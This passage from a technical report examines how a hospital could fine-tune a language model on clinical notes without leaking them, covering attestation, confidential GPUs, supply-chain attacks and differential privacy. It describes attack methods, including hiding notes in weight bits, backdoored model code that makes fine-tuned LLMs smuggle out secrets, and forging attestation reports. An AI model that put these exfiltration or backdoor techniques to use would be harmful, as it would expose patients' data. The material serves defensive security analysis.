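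Waiting was also far from universal in early 2026. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had turned on its waiting period at some point by the end of April. The later three-day default will have raised that share, but many developers will keep installing new versions immediately, and those who do wait will do so for different lengths of time.

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that waiting to install updates leaves less careful users to be hacked first. He would prefer registries to hold every release for some days before distributing it, as the Debian project does for 2 to 10 days before software enters its testing version. Woodruff agrees that this would be better, but thinks it would be hard to impose on registries whose users expect instant publication. On fairness, he argues that people who wait rely mainly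 on security companies, which profit from finding malware quickly. PyPI has not announced a holding period of this kind, so the hospital's developer has to set one.

### Different waits for different layers

A single waiting period would be too long for some parts of the training stack and unnecessary for others. Linux packages from a distribution such as Debian already pass through human maintainers and a delay, and Nesbitt argues that a further wait would do more harm by delaying security fixes than it would prevent. An open-weight model needs no updates during a project, so the developer can pin its hash and leave it unchanged. On rented servers, the developer doesn't control the GPU driver, so the hospital would need a contract that sets a deadline for the operator's security patches.

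| Layer | Main risk | Reasonable timing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and Container Toolkit, shared servers | Another customer exploits a known flaw | As soon as a short test run succeeds |
| Ray, MLflow and similar services | Attackers search networks for them | At once, with network access closed until then |
| Python packages inside the job | A hijacked release | After seven days, sooner for a fix the job needs |
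| Linux packages from a distribution | A known flaw stays open | No added wait |

A driver update can also force changes to CUDA and PyTorch, so the test run should include a few training steps on invented notes. If the hospital's training run lasts three days on servers nobody else uses, the operator can patch just before it starts and leave the driver unchanged until it ends.

The company that asked NVIDIA about CVE-2026-24187 had to decide whether servers on a financial customer's network with no outside connection still needed a patch. Its post, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, lists 11 servers with five different driver versions. Each update requires an offline transfer and a formal change procedure, so patching all of them takes considerable work.

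Isolation makes r smaller but not zero, because code running on the servers can still use the flaw. New Python packages presumably arrive by the same offline transfer as the driver updates, and one of them could be malicious. The customer's own staff can also run jobs. If everyone with an account is allowed to see all the data, the patch can wait for the next planned maintenance. If the servers hold records that one department must keep from another, the driver flaw could let an ordinary user read another department's records without any outside connection. In that case, the customer should patch as soon as its change procedure allows.

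## What hardware isolation and remote attestation prove

Hardware isolation can keep the cloud operator's software from accessing the hospital's notes, and remote attestation can show the hospital which software image its rented servers started. Neither shows that the image is harmless. A hijacked package in the image can read every note, and the hardware shields both the package and the notes from the operator.

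The hospital would need a confidential virtual machine to protect data in main memory and a GPU in confidential mode to protect data on the GPU, with the two protected environments working together. AMD's technology for such virtual machines is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) lists SEV-SNP as available on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and TDX on Google's and Microsoft's.

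### How a confidential virtual machine starts

A hypervisor can normally read all the memory of the virtual machines it runs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's design prevents this. A separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, creates a new key for each virtual machine. The chip's memory controller uses the key to encrypt the machine's private data before it reaches main memory. The hypervisor still schedules the virtual machine and passes on its disk and network traffic, but it never gets the key. The chip also records which virtual machine owns each 4 kB page of memory, so the hypervisor can't swap pages or restore old contents unnoticed.

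To start the virtual machine, the hypervisor loads the initial software one page at a time. The Secure Processor adds each page to a running hash:

new digest = SHA-384(previous digest, hash of the page, address, page type, permissions)

Each digest includes the previous one, and the last is the launch measurement. Changing a single byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, therefore changes the measurement. In a typical setup, it covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel and its start-up options, a small start-up file system, and the processor's initial state. TDX works broadly the same way.

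### How the GPU joins

NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA publishes few details of the mode, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper from IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructs how it works on an H100 GPU using the open parts of the driver, NVIDIA's patents and intercepted messages.

The driver runs inside the virtual machine and sends the GPU its firmware, which the GPU runs only if NVIDIA has signed it. The driver and the GPU then agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The GPU also blocks the host from its protected memory and most of its control registers. When the researchers tried to read all 4.2 million register positions from the host, only 1,042 returned anything other than zero or an error. They couldn't find out what those 1,042 are for because NVIDIA doesn't document them.

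The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the sender encrypts the data and puts it in a shared buffer. The receiver then copies it out and decrypts it.

The GPU produces its own attestation report, with room for 64 hashes of its firmware and settings. A program in the virtual machine checks that the report's signature traces back to NVIDIA and queries an NVIDIA service to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. It then compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the driver and firmware. NVIDIA therefore supplies both the firmware and the values used to check it. The security company CENSUS evaluated confidential GPUs in the cloud and found that attestation worked as expected, but that outsiders can't verify the firmware it depends on.

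### How the hospital checks the reports and releases the key

The hospital keeps the notes encrypted in the operator's storage and holds the decryption key. After it starts, the virtual machine creates a new key pair for an encrypted connection and requests an attestation report from the Secure Processor. It can include 64 bytes of its own data in the report, and it uses them for a hash of its public key and a random number that the hospital has just sent. The random number shows that the report is new, and the public key shows that the connection ends inside the measured machine rather than at an impostor.

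The Secure Processor signs the report with a key that is unique to the chip and its firmware version. The hospital's checking program reads the chip's identity and firmware version from the report and downloads the matching certificates from AMD. It confirms that the certificates lead back to AMD's root key and checks the report's signature. The hospital should keep its own copy of the root key.

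A valid signature proves only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip. The program must also check that the launch measurement has the expected value, that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough and that the 64 bytes are right. The hospital also needs a valid report from each GPU, which makes 18 reports in total for two servers with eight GPUs each. Intel offers a service that checks a TDX report itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA.

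The hospital sends the decryption key over the encrypted connection only after all these checks pass. If the operator had started a different kernel, the measurement would not match and the hospital would withhold the key.

### The trusted computing base before and after

| Component | Ordinary server | Confidential virtual machine and GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor, host operating system | Inside | Outside |
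| Agent of Slurm or Kubernetes on the host | Inside | Outside |
| Network between the servers | Inside | Outside if the servers encrypt and authenticate their traffic |
| Guest kernel | Inside | Inside |
| GPU driver, CUDA | Inside | Inside |
| PyTorch, NCCL, data loader, other packages | Inside | Inside |
| Processor, GPU and their firmware | Inside | Inside |
| People who can physically reach the running servers | Inside | Inside |
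| Whoever approves the expected measurements | No such role | Inside |

The first two rows describe a considerable gain. An operator's administrator can no longer copy the memory of the hospital's job, and neither can another customer who breaks out of a neighbouring virtual machine and takes over the hypervisor. The driver and container flaws that threaten shared GPU servers are therefore much less dangerous when exploited from outside the hospital's virtual machine, although a program inside it could still exploit them.

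SEV-SNP still requires some trust in the operator. As Asad and colleagues point out, the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building. SEV-SNP treats that company as an adversary when it runs the hypervisor but relies on it, as the building's owner, to keep people from tampering with running machines.

Nearly all the code that the hospital was worried about can still access the notes in readable form. PyTorch, NCCL and 200 other packages run inside the protected machine, and the hardware doesn't isolate them from one another.

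### Why a valid report does not make the data safe

If the hardware works and the measurement covers all the software, a genuine attestation report with a measurement that matches the approved value proves that the approved software is running. It does not prove that the data is safe, because the measurement, as Asad and colleagues write, is "identity, not behavior".

Suppose the hospital's developer had built the image on 30 April 2026, during the 42 minutes when the malicious version of PyTorch Lightning was on PyPI. The developer calculates the expected measurement and sends it to the hospital, which approves it. When the servers start, their measurements match and the hospital releases the key. The training script then imports Lightning, and the malware starts in the same process as the data loader, even though every check has worked as designed.

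Isolation can also make such malware harder to notice. The operator's security tools can't search the memory of a confidential virtual machine, and if the malware sends the notes out over an encrypted connection, the operator sees the traffic but not its contents.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in their survey of trusted computing in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. A trusted computer can show that an output came from a particular program and input, but not that the program does what its user wanted. With closed software such as CUDA, the hospital can't examine the program to check.

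Attestation is still useful because it lets a hospital check that a machine has started the image the hospital has reason to trust. If fifty hospitals paid for a joint review of one image, each could confirm that its own servers had started exactly that image. Without attestation, the operator could start an unreviewed image without the hospital knowing. But attestation is not evidence that the image itself is safe. If the hospital believes there is a 5 percent chance that the image is malicious, it should still believe so after a valid report.

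### Changes after the measurement

The launch measurement covers what the hypervisor loads at the start. It leaves out file systems the machine mounts later, code it downloads and anything that changes while it runs. PyTorch and the CUDA libraries take up several gigabytes and are normally stored on disk, so a careless setup could measure the kernel but none of the training software.

The developer can extend the measurement to a read-only disk. A tool divides the disk into blocks, hashes each one, then hashes the hashes until a single root hash remains. The developer puts this root hash into the kernel's start-up options, which the launch measurement covers. The kernel then checks each block as it reads it and rejects altered blocks.

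This method doesn't cover files that arrive during training. If the start-up script runs pip to install the latest packages, the measurement stays the same whatever pip fetches. A report also wouldn't show that the operator's storage service replaced one of the run's checkpoints with a malicious one, so the job still has to check each checkpoint's fingerprint before loading it.

Exploiting a flaw in the guest kernel doesn't change the launch measurement either, so even a report generated after the attack would look the same. TDX has extra registers to which the virtual machine can add hashes of software it loads later, but these help only if the loading software accurately records everything it loads.

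Designers sometimes leave something important out of the launch measurement. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes earlier research on ACPI tables, which the host uses to tell the guest about its hardware. The tables can contain small programs that the guest kernel runs, but the measurement doesn't cover them. A malicious host could use them to put its own code into the kernel of a machine with a valid attestation report.

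### Who approves each update

Someone has to calculate the expected measurement in advance. If the hospital wants to do this from source code, every part of the image must be reproducible, which is hard for GPU software.

Every update also changes the expected measurement. If the developer rebuilds the image once a week, the hospital has 52 new measurements to approve each year. It could approve whatever the developer sends, but it would then be protected only against the operator, not the developer or its suppliers. To approve updates properly, it would have to examine what had changed, which has all the difficulties of reviewing code.

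AMD lets the image's owner sign the expected measurement before launch, and the Secure Processor will not start an image that doesn't match. The hospital can then accept every image from a particular signer instead of keeping a list of measurements. But this makes the hospital rely on the security of the signer's release process, and LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed the malicious version 1.107.0 in October 2026.

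The hospital can also set a minimum version for the processor's firmware, and its checking program will reject older versions. If the operator is slow to install a fix, the hospital must either lower the minimum or postpone its training run.

### What leaks on the way to the GPU

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also examines six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, all of which an attacker who controls the host can observe.

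| Traffic | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | Encrypted contents, but readable and alterable queue information |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Encrypted, but the time taken can reveal the size |
| Reports of memory errors | Encrypted, apart from a visible counter |
| Management of memory shared by processor and GPU | Mostly encrypted, with an exposed set-up channel |
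| Wiping of GPU memory | Signed but readable commands, unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The exposed queue information could let an attacker repeat, reorder or drop some commands. None of the confirmed leaks reveals the contents of a note. But the notes travel as CUDA data, the one kind of traffic the researchers could not fully trace. They inferred that CUDA encrypts the data because they saw it fetch encryption keys and call encryption routines.

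*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports that a probe counted 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption routine while 8.25 GiB of data moved from a GPU to the processor. This is good evidence that the bulk data was encrypted on that path, although the test covered only one direction and used a newer GPU.

### Attacks on the processors

#### Tapping the memory

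*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, first published in October 2025, that undermines attestation on current server processors. The researchers placed a device between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted traffic. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup.

The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, identical data at the same address gives the same encrypted value as long as the encryption key stays the same. An observer can therefore recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. When a program makes a digital signature, its secret signing key determines which entries it looks up in a table. The researchers recognised those entries and used them to work out the signing key.

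Researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine. With it, they could sign false TDX reports for software that had no protection. They could also present another computer's GPU report as their own, and so pass NVIDIA's attestation while running the work on an unprotected GPU. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

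AMD and Intel don't plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because SEV-SNP is not meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD also declined to act on a related attack, Battering RAM. But in December 2025 it released fixes for another attack that requires physical access, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

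A forged report would lead the hospital to send its key to an unprotected machine. The attacker needs physical access to only one processor, which can be outside the operator's data centre, because a signing key taken from a second-hand server can sign false reports about any machine. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only processors known to be in a secure place. On AMD systems this requires a report that names the individual chip, since AMD also lets cloud providers use signing keys that hide the chip's identity. The hospital would still depend on the operator to list its chips truthfully and guard them.

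#### Forging reports with software alone

Shen and Qin forged AMD attestation reports without touching the hardware. Their attack works on Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP, and requires only control of the host and its firmware storage. A malicious operator has both, and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against such an operator.

AMD derives the signing key for each firmware version from a secret root seed in the chip. In simplified form:

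seed for version v = root seed, hashed 255 − v times

The seed for version 11 has gone through 244 hashes and the seed for version 10 through 245. Someone with the version 11 seed can hash it once more to get the version 10 seed, but nobody can reverse a hash to get a newer seed. An attacker who breaks into old firmware should therefore be unable to imitate an updated machine. But Shen and Qin ran their own code on the Secure Processor, using a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, and extracted the root seed. With it they could sign reports for any firmware version, so setting a minimum version no longer helps.

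AMD replied that the extraction needed no further action because it depended on the earlier flaw. But that flaw is in code that AMD can't change in chips it has already made. The hospital's safest course is to refuse Milan processors. AMD certifies each processor family separately, so a Milan chip can't pass as a newer one.

#### Watching patterns of access

A hypervisor can also learn something from which parts of memory a program uses and when. AMD's *TDXRay* responds to a study that traced such patterns in Intel's confidential virtual machines. AMD considers these techniques already known and outside the scope of SEV-SNP's protections. They could reveal information about the hospital's notes, because a tokenizer looks up each fragment of a note in a table and the pattern of lookups may depend on the text. AMD advises writing code whose memory use doesn't depend on secret data, which few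 developers of training software have had reason to do.

### The cost of training on several GPUs

Employees of Confidential.ai, which develops attestation tools, ran the Blackwell benchmark to measure how much confidential mode slows down AI work. The company benefits if the slowdown looks small, but they describe their method in detail. They used one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and two Intel Xeon 6 processors, a generation that Intel lists among those affected by TEE.fail. They ran each job with and without protection on the same hardware and disks.

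| Work | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% more time |
| Training the same model, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time |
| Training a mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 8 | 11% more time |
| Inference, mixture-of-experts model, tuned software | 8 | About 3% less output |
| Inference, tuned software | 1 | Under 1% less output |
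| Inference, unmodified software | 1 | 34% to 39% less output |

The often-quoted overhead of 1 to 3 percent is for inference (running a finished model) with well-tuned software, so the hospital should not use it to plan a training run. The benchmark attributes all of the training overhead to encrypting the data that GPUs exchange. It reports that NCCL's main combining operation runs about 10 percent slower with protection, but its own figures of 156 GB a second with protection and 185 without give a drop of nearly 16 percent.

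Copying data from the processor to a GPU was about 15 times slower, at 3.5 GB a second instead of 51.6. This hardly matters for the hospital, because its million notes make about 500 million tokens, or 2 GB at four bytes each, which would take less than a second to copy.

On H100 GPUs, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not between the GPUs themselves. Gradients and hidden states therefore cross the NVLink connections unencrypted, and someone who could tap those connections could try to reconstruct notes from the captured data. Blackwell GPUs also encrypt traffic between GPUs.

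#### Training on two servers

Training across several servers is harder. Fast clusters let network cards read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so data has to go from one GPU to its server's processor, over the network to the other server's processor, and then to the other GPU. The benchmark did not measure this arrangement. A new standard would let a confidential virtual machine admit GPUs and network cards directly. Linux received its first support for parts of the standard in February 2026, but it was not yet usable on the benchmark server.

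The two servers also have to encrypt and authenticate the traffic between them. Otherwise the operator, which controls the network, could read the notes through PyTorch's unprotected connections, however well the hardware protected the memory. The hospital could prevent this by checking both servers' reports and then giving them a shared key for the connection.

The network could become a bottleneck. If the two servers exchange 16-bit gradients for all 7 billion parameters, each has to send about 14 GB at every training step. At 100 gigabits a second, this takes at least 1.1 seconds, not counting encryption.

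The hospital could avoid the problem by using one server. Training its model needs about 112 GB of GPU memory plus working space, and eight 80 GB GPUs have 640 GB. A three-day run on 16 GPUs would take about six days on eight, or nearly seven if protection adds 13 percent.

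## Running training code without trusting it

The hospital can assume that some of the training stack is malicious, let it read the notes, and check everything that comes out. This is called confinement, which means running code so that it can use data but can send it out only through a checked exit. Complete confinement would have kept the credential thieves of recent years from getting anything out of a training job. But the trained model has to leave, and it is large enough to hold all of the hospital's notes. Differential privacy can limit what the model reveals about any one patient, though it lowers the model's quality somewhat.

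### The exits to close

| Exit | How notes could leave | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Code sends them to an outside server | Block every connection, including DNS |
| Storage | Code writes them where others can read | Give the job its own temporary disk and wipe it afterwards |
| Logs | An error message quotes a note, or figures encode one | Release only a few rounded figures |
| Interactive sessions | A developer prints a note on the screen | Forbid sessions, or check every answer |
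| Trained model | The weights contain notes | Limit how much each note can affect the weights |

A log that contains only numbers can still leak text. An average error reported to six digits carries about 20 bits of information. Over 10,000 training steps, malicious code that chose those digits could send out 25 kB, enough for about 50 notes if each 2 kB note compresses to 500 bytes. If the job reports only two digits, once every 100 steps, the total falls to 83 bytes, which is less than one compressed note.

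### Blocking outgoing traffic

The malicious packages that stole credentials had to send them over the internet. Without an outgoing connection, they would have failed at that step or earlier. The hijacked PyTorch Lightning, for example, had to download a JavaScript runtime before its main script could start.

A partial network block is much weaker than a full one. Blocking only web traffic would not have stopped the false torchtriton package, which communicated over DNS. A list of permitted sites can also fail if it includes GitHub, because the background program in LiteLLM 1.107.0 looked up its server's address there.

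Connections within the cluster matter too. If the hospital's job could reach Kubernetes but not the internet, malware like that in the March attack on LiteLLM might still plant a program outside the job, where nothing blocks its traffic.

Blocking the training job's traffic does not protect the developer's laptops and build systems, which need the internet. The hospital should therefore release its decryption key only to the confined job.

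Developers lose some conveniences. A confined job can't download packages, so someone has to put them all into the image beforehand and rebuild it if one is missing. The job can't send its error figures to an outside monitoring service, and nobody can log in to find out why it has stalled.

*Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-learning teams at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre need to choose and change their own software quickly, and that central staff can't keep up with their requests. The centre is therefore building workspaces that users manage themselves. It is still developing air-gapped environments for sensitive data, which have no connection to outside networks.

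These restrictions are a modest burden for a three-day run with finished code, but they are much harder to accept while the developer is still trying out settings.

### Letting developers work without seeing the notes

Bing and colleagues' system, INTCC, lets a developer work live by dividing the protected environment in two. The developer types commands in a controller, which holds no notes. The notes, the model and PyTorch are in a separate runtime, which has no outside network connection and can't write to the host's files.

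Suppose the developer asks for the length of every note. The controller has only a stand-in for the collection, so it sends the runtime the name of the operation and a random reference number. The runtime does the calculation, keeps the result and returns a new reference number. The developer can use that number in later commands but can't see the result it refers to.

The runtime gives every object one of five labels, from most to least sensitive:

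| Label | What it marks | What the data still needs |
|---|---|---|
| High | Raw notes | Strict isolation |
| Transformation | Text with identifying details | Masking of those details |
| Aggregation | Intermediate results, such as gradients | Averaging over a batch |
| Noise | Averages | Random noise |
| Low | Cleared results | Nothing, so it may leave |

When an operation combines several objects, the result gets the most sensitive label among them. For example, adding a public number to a figure from a raw note gives a result labelled high. Only a function that auditors have approved in advance can make a label less sensitive.

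Statistics can stay useful after the runtime adds noise. In one test, Bing and colleagues estimated the 90th-percentile length of a set of news articles. The true value was 1,539 tokens and the noisy one was 1,556. With either figure, a developer would set the model's maximum length to 2,048.

Previews of text are riskier. The masking tool found 95.6 percent of the sensitive details in a test on 5,000 samples. At that rate, if the hospital's developer previewed 100 notes with ten such details each, the tool would leave about 44 of the 1,000 details visible. The rate for clinical notes could be quite different, because the categories that Bing and colleagues list include places and times but not people's names.

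The hospital can also check afterwards that the runtime followed the rules. The runtime logs each operation and puts a hash of the log into an attestation report. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the logged operations followed the rules. The proof doesn't reveal the developer's commands.

INTCC stopped every attempt by its own designers to print raw data, save it to a file or send it over the web, but these attacks were simple. The designers acknowledge that INTCC doesn't prevent covert channels, in which code might, for example, encode a message in the time each command takes.

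Fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples took about 4.5 percent longer with INTCC. With 10,000 examples, three models of 6.9 to 8 billion parameters took 0.75 to 0.9 percent longer. The percentage is smaller because much of the added time is fixed. Bing and colleagues compared INTCC with the same job in a single confidential container, so the hospital would also have to count the time added by the hardware protection itself.

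The label rules don't settle whether the finished model can be released. Its weights depend on raw notes, so they are also labeled high, and the developer can't have them until someone approves a function that lowers that label. Bing and colleagues give examples of functions that mask details in text or add noise to statistics, but neither kind can establish that 7 billion weights are safe to release.

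### How notes can leave inside the model

Changing the last bit of a 16-bit weight usually alters its value by less than 1 percent, which hardly affects the model. Malicious code could use that bit to store data:

7,000,000,000 weights × 1 bit = 7,000,000,000 bits = 875 MB

The hospital's 2 GB of notes would all fit if they compressed fourfold, to 500 MB. The model would still draft discharge letters, and the developer would take the notes away in a file the contract entitles it to.

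The hospital could replace the last bit of every weight with a random one before releasing the model. This would destroy the hidden copy, but an attacker who expected it could write code that uses other bits or trains the model to memorise notes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that malicious code supplied with a downloaded model can make the fine-tuned model carry secrets out of a training environment with no outside connection. In 30 audits of that code, two AI models failed to recognise the attack.

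A smaller output leaves less room for hidden data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. If the developer received only 20 million added weights, one bit in each would hold 2.5 MB, or about 5,000 compressed notes. Leaking even that 0.5 percent of the collection would be a serious breach.

*DLBOX* (Hur, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can completely prevent training code from leaking records through its output. The paper treats training code as a function that turns records into a model. A malicious developer could write a function that returns one of the records instead. Even a function that outputs only yes or no could reveal whether a record has a particular value. The paper concludes that no function can produce a working model without making it possible to reconstruct records, because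 a model that has learned from the records must contain information about them, and a developer who collects enough of that information can reconstruct records.

They rely on earlier work on differential privacy rather than proving the claim themselves. Their argument shows that a useful model contains some information about the collection, but not that it gives away a particular record. For example, a model may learn from thousands of notes that letters about heart failure usually mention the patient's weight, without revealing what any one patient weighs.

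### Checking that training treats every record alike

DLBox, the system that Hur and colleagues built, releases a model only if its training followed three rules:

- The code prepares every record in the same way.
- Every gradient comes from an error that the code calculates in the same way for each record.
- Only these gradients change the model, and every record contributes to them.

The rules are based on the idea that honest training uses patterns shared by many records and doesn't need to single one out. Copying notes into the weights breaks the third rule, because the copied bits don't come from gradients.

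Like INTCC, DLBox runs the developer's code apart from the data and has it work with references to the data. DLBox keeps a history of the operations on each record and compares the histories. The developer must use standard components to feed in data and run the training, so that DLBox can identify where to check.

Hur and colleagues measured the protection by counting how many training images an attacker could recover from one released model. They counted an image as recovered if it was similar enough to the original and a separate model could classify it correctly. They compared DLBox with weaker checks, using a standard set of small photos and a set of chest X-rays.

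| What the data owner checks | Strongest attack left | Photos recovered, of 60,000 | X-rays recovered, of 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Copying the files | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| The output has the format of a model | Encoding images in the weights | 17,060 | 1,853 |
| The model also performs well | Making the model memorise images | 2,470 | 53 |
| The code also doesn't memorise images deliberately | Reconstructing images from gradients | About 3 | 1 |
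| DLBox's three rules | Reconstructing images from the finished model | About 0 | About 0 |

A hospital that tested only whether its model wrote good letters would be using the check in the third row, which still let an attacker recover 53 X-rays from a single model. DLBox was much better at preventing such leaks, and it made training 4 percent longer on average and 38 percent longer at worst.

The leakage tests used only image models, though, so they don't show how well DLBox protects text. One correct sentence from a note can identify a patient, even if a blurred X-ray would be useless to an attacker. Language models sometimes repeat rare training text word for word even after honest training, and the three rules don't prevent this.

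Applying the same rule to every record can also let some records influence the model more than others. Hur and colleagues concede that a developer who already knows part of a record could write a filter that runs on every record but lets only that one affect the model. A developer who knew a patient's name and admission date might learn the rest of that patient's note this way.

The rules can also reject honest work. Developers sometimes train more often on rare cases so that the model learns them too, which breaks the third rule as written. For debugging, Hur and colleagues suggest letting the developer see some intermediate data and treating the records behind it, perhaps tens or a hundred, as leaked. Some hospitals could not accept even a leak of that size.

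### Limiting what one record can change

Differential privacy limits the effect of each record directly. Let M be the training procedure, D the hospital's collection and D′ the same collection with one note changed. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr stands for probability. The smaller ε and δ are, the less the trained model can depend on any one note. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a certain note was in the collection. The table shows the highest confidence the attacker could reach after studying the model.

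| ε | e^ε | Attacker's highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98% |

The δ term allows for rare failures, and it has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of notes in the collection. A procedure that published each of the hospital's million notes with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with a δ of 0.00001, yet it would publish ten notes on average.

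The formula also shows why a useful model has to reveal something about the notes. If ε and δ were both zero, changing one note would not affect the probability of any result. The hospital could then change every note, one at a time, and the probabilities would stay the same, so the model would have learned nothing from the notes.

A privacy guarantee set for each note protects a patient less the more notes they have. For a patient with ten notes, an ε of 2 per note amounts to an ε of 20, which is practically no guarantee. The hospital should therefore ask for a limit on ε per patient.

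The guarantee holds whatever the developer does with the model later, even if they spend years searching the weights. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states the underlying rule that a computation can't weaken the guarantee if it doesn't use the original data.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training algorithm. The training program computes a separate gradient for each note and shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length C to that length. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C before updating the model. Shrinking the gradients limits how much one note can change the model, and the noise hides whether that note was in the training data.

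The noise makes learning harder, especially for large models, because the program adds it to every weight and its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. If the noise on each weight is typically about as large as C, its total length is about 84,000 × C for 7 billion weights and 4,500 × C for 20 million. The gradients of 1,000 notes add up to at most 1,000 × C. Training can still work because the noise partly cancels out over many steps while the notes' gradients keep pointing in similar directions. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that private fine-tuning still often makes models considerably less useful, and that training fewer weights helps.

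Li and colleagues tested this defence against their own attack. With an ε of 4, the attack recovered no secrets, but the model lost more than half of its gains from fine-tuning. They also warn that malicious code running in the same program could switch the protection off, so the noise has to come from code that the training code can't reach.

### Training code that nobody has to inspect

CITADEL++, a system by Chen and colleagues, meets this requirement by combining differential privacy with a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code. Several hospitals can use it to train a model together. Each hospital needs to trust the system's published service code but doesn't have to read the developer's code.

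The developer supplies two programs. The first reads the notes and computes gradients. The service code then shrinks the gradients and adds the noise, and the second program uses the result to update the model.

The program that reads the notes runs without administrator rights and can communicate only with the service code. It restarts at every training step in a new process with a clean file system and receives only the notes for that step, so it can't collect notes in a file and release them later. The program that updates the weights never receives the notes, so it can't hide anything about them in the weights beyond what the noisy gradients reveal.

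The noise comes in pieces, one for each hospital. Each piece looks random and hides that hospital's gradients, and the pieces add up to exactly the noise the final model needs. Even if all the other hospitals conspired with the developer, the full noise would still protect the remaining hospital. The service code also stops the training when it reaches the agreed limit on ε, and it discards the decryption keys after sharing them, so the developer can't secretly run the training again.

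Chen and colleagues' largest test used RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, to sort news articles into four categories. After 1,000 steps, its accuracy had reached or was approaching that of training without privacy. The sandbox added 3.6 percent to each step's time at a batch size of 64. For a tiny model that recognises handwritten digits, it added 44.3 percent, because starting the sandbox and passing data in and out took up a larger share of the time. Sorting news is much easier than drafting a discharge letter, so the hospital shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

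The design leaves a possible gap because the sandbox starts a new process for each step, not for each note. Malicious code could let one note influence the gradients that the code returns for all the others in that step. The noise might then be too weak, because its size is set on the assumption that each note affects only its own gradient. A separate process for each note would prevent this but would be slow.

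The updating program may also test the model on a confidential test set. The description includes no step that adds noise to that data, so the hospital should supply invented notes for testing.

### What still has to be trusted

| System | Software that could still break confidentiality | Not covered | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTCC | PyTorch and other libraries in the runtime, the label checker, the approved functions | Covert channels, release of the finished model | 8 billion parameters |
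| DLBox | PyTorch, PyTorch Lightning, the rule checker | Side channels, text memorised in honest training | About 330 million parameters |
| CITADEL++ | The service code and the libraries it uses | Side channels, physical attacks | About 125 million parameters |

All three systems also depend on the guest kernel, the GPU driver, the processor, the GPU, and the firmware on both chips. Hur and colleagues used a GPU without a confidential mode and assumed it was trustworthy.

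The checking code is short enough to review. INTCC's core has about 3,200 lines and CITADEL++'s training components have 7,500. At 200 lines an hour and $100 an hour, reviewing them would cost about $1,600 and $3,750 respectively. But each system also has its own dependencies. INTCC, for example, uses outside packages to mask text, add noise and produce its proofs, and an attacker could hijack any of them.

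### Whether a hijacked library stays confined

These designs mainly defend against a dishonest developer. A hijacked library may run on the trusted side of the barrier, but the attacker who hijacked it, unlike the developer, doesn't receive the trained model.

| Hijacked component | INTCC | DLBox | CITADEL++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package used only by the developer's own script | Confined | Confined | Confined |
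| PyTorch, tokenizer | Inside the trusted part, with no outside connection | Inside the trusted part | Confined, unless the service code loads the same copy |
| NCCL | Inside the trusted part | Inside the trusted part | Confined, but can't connect GPUs in separate sandboxes |
| GPU driver, guest kernel | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |

DLBox would have failed against one of the real attacks, the malicious version of PyTorch Lightning from April 2026. DLBox uses PyTorch Lightning for training and has to run it beside the data, so the malicious version would have had access to the notes. Hur and colleagues assume that open-source libraries such as PyTorch are trustworthy because their maintainers manage them carefully, but they let the data owner choose the libraries.

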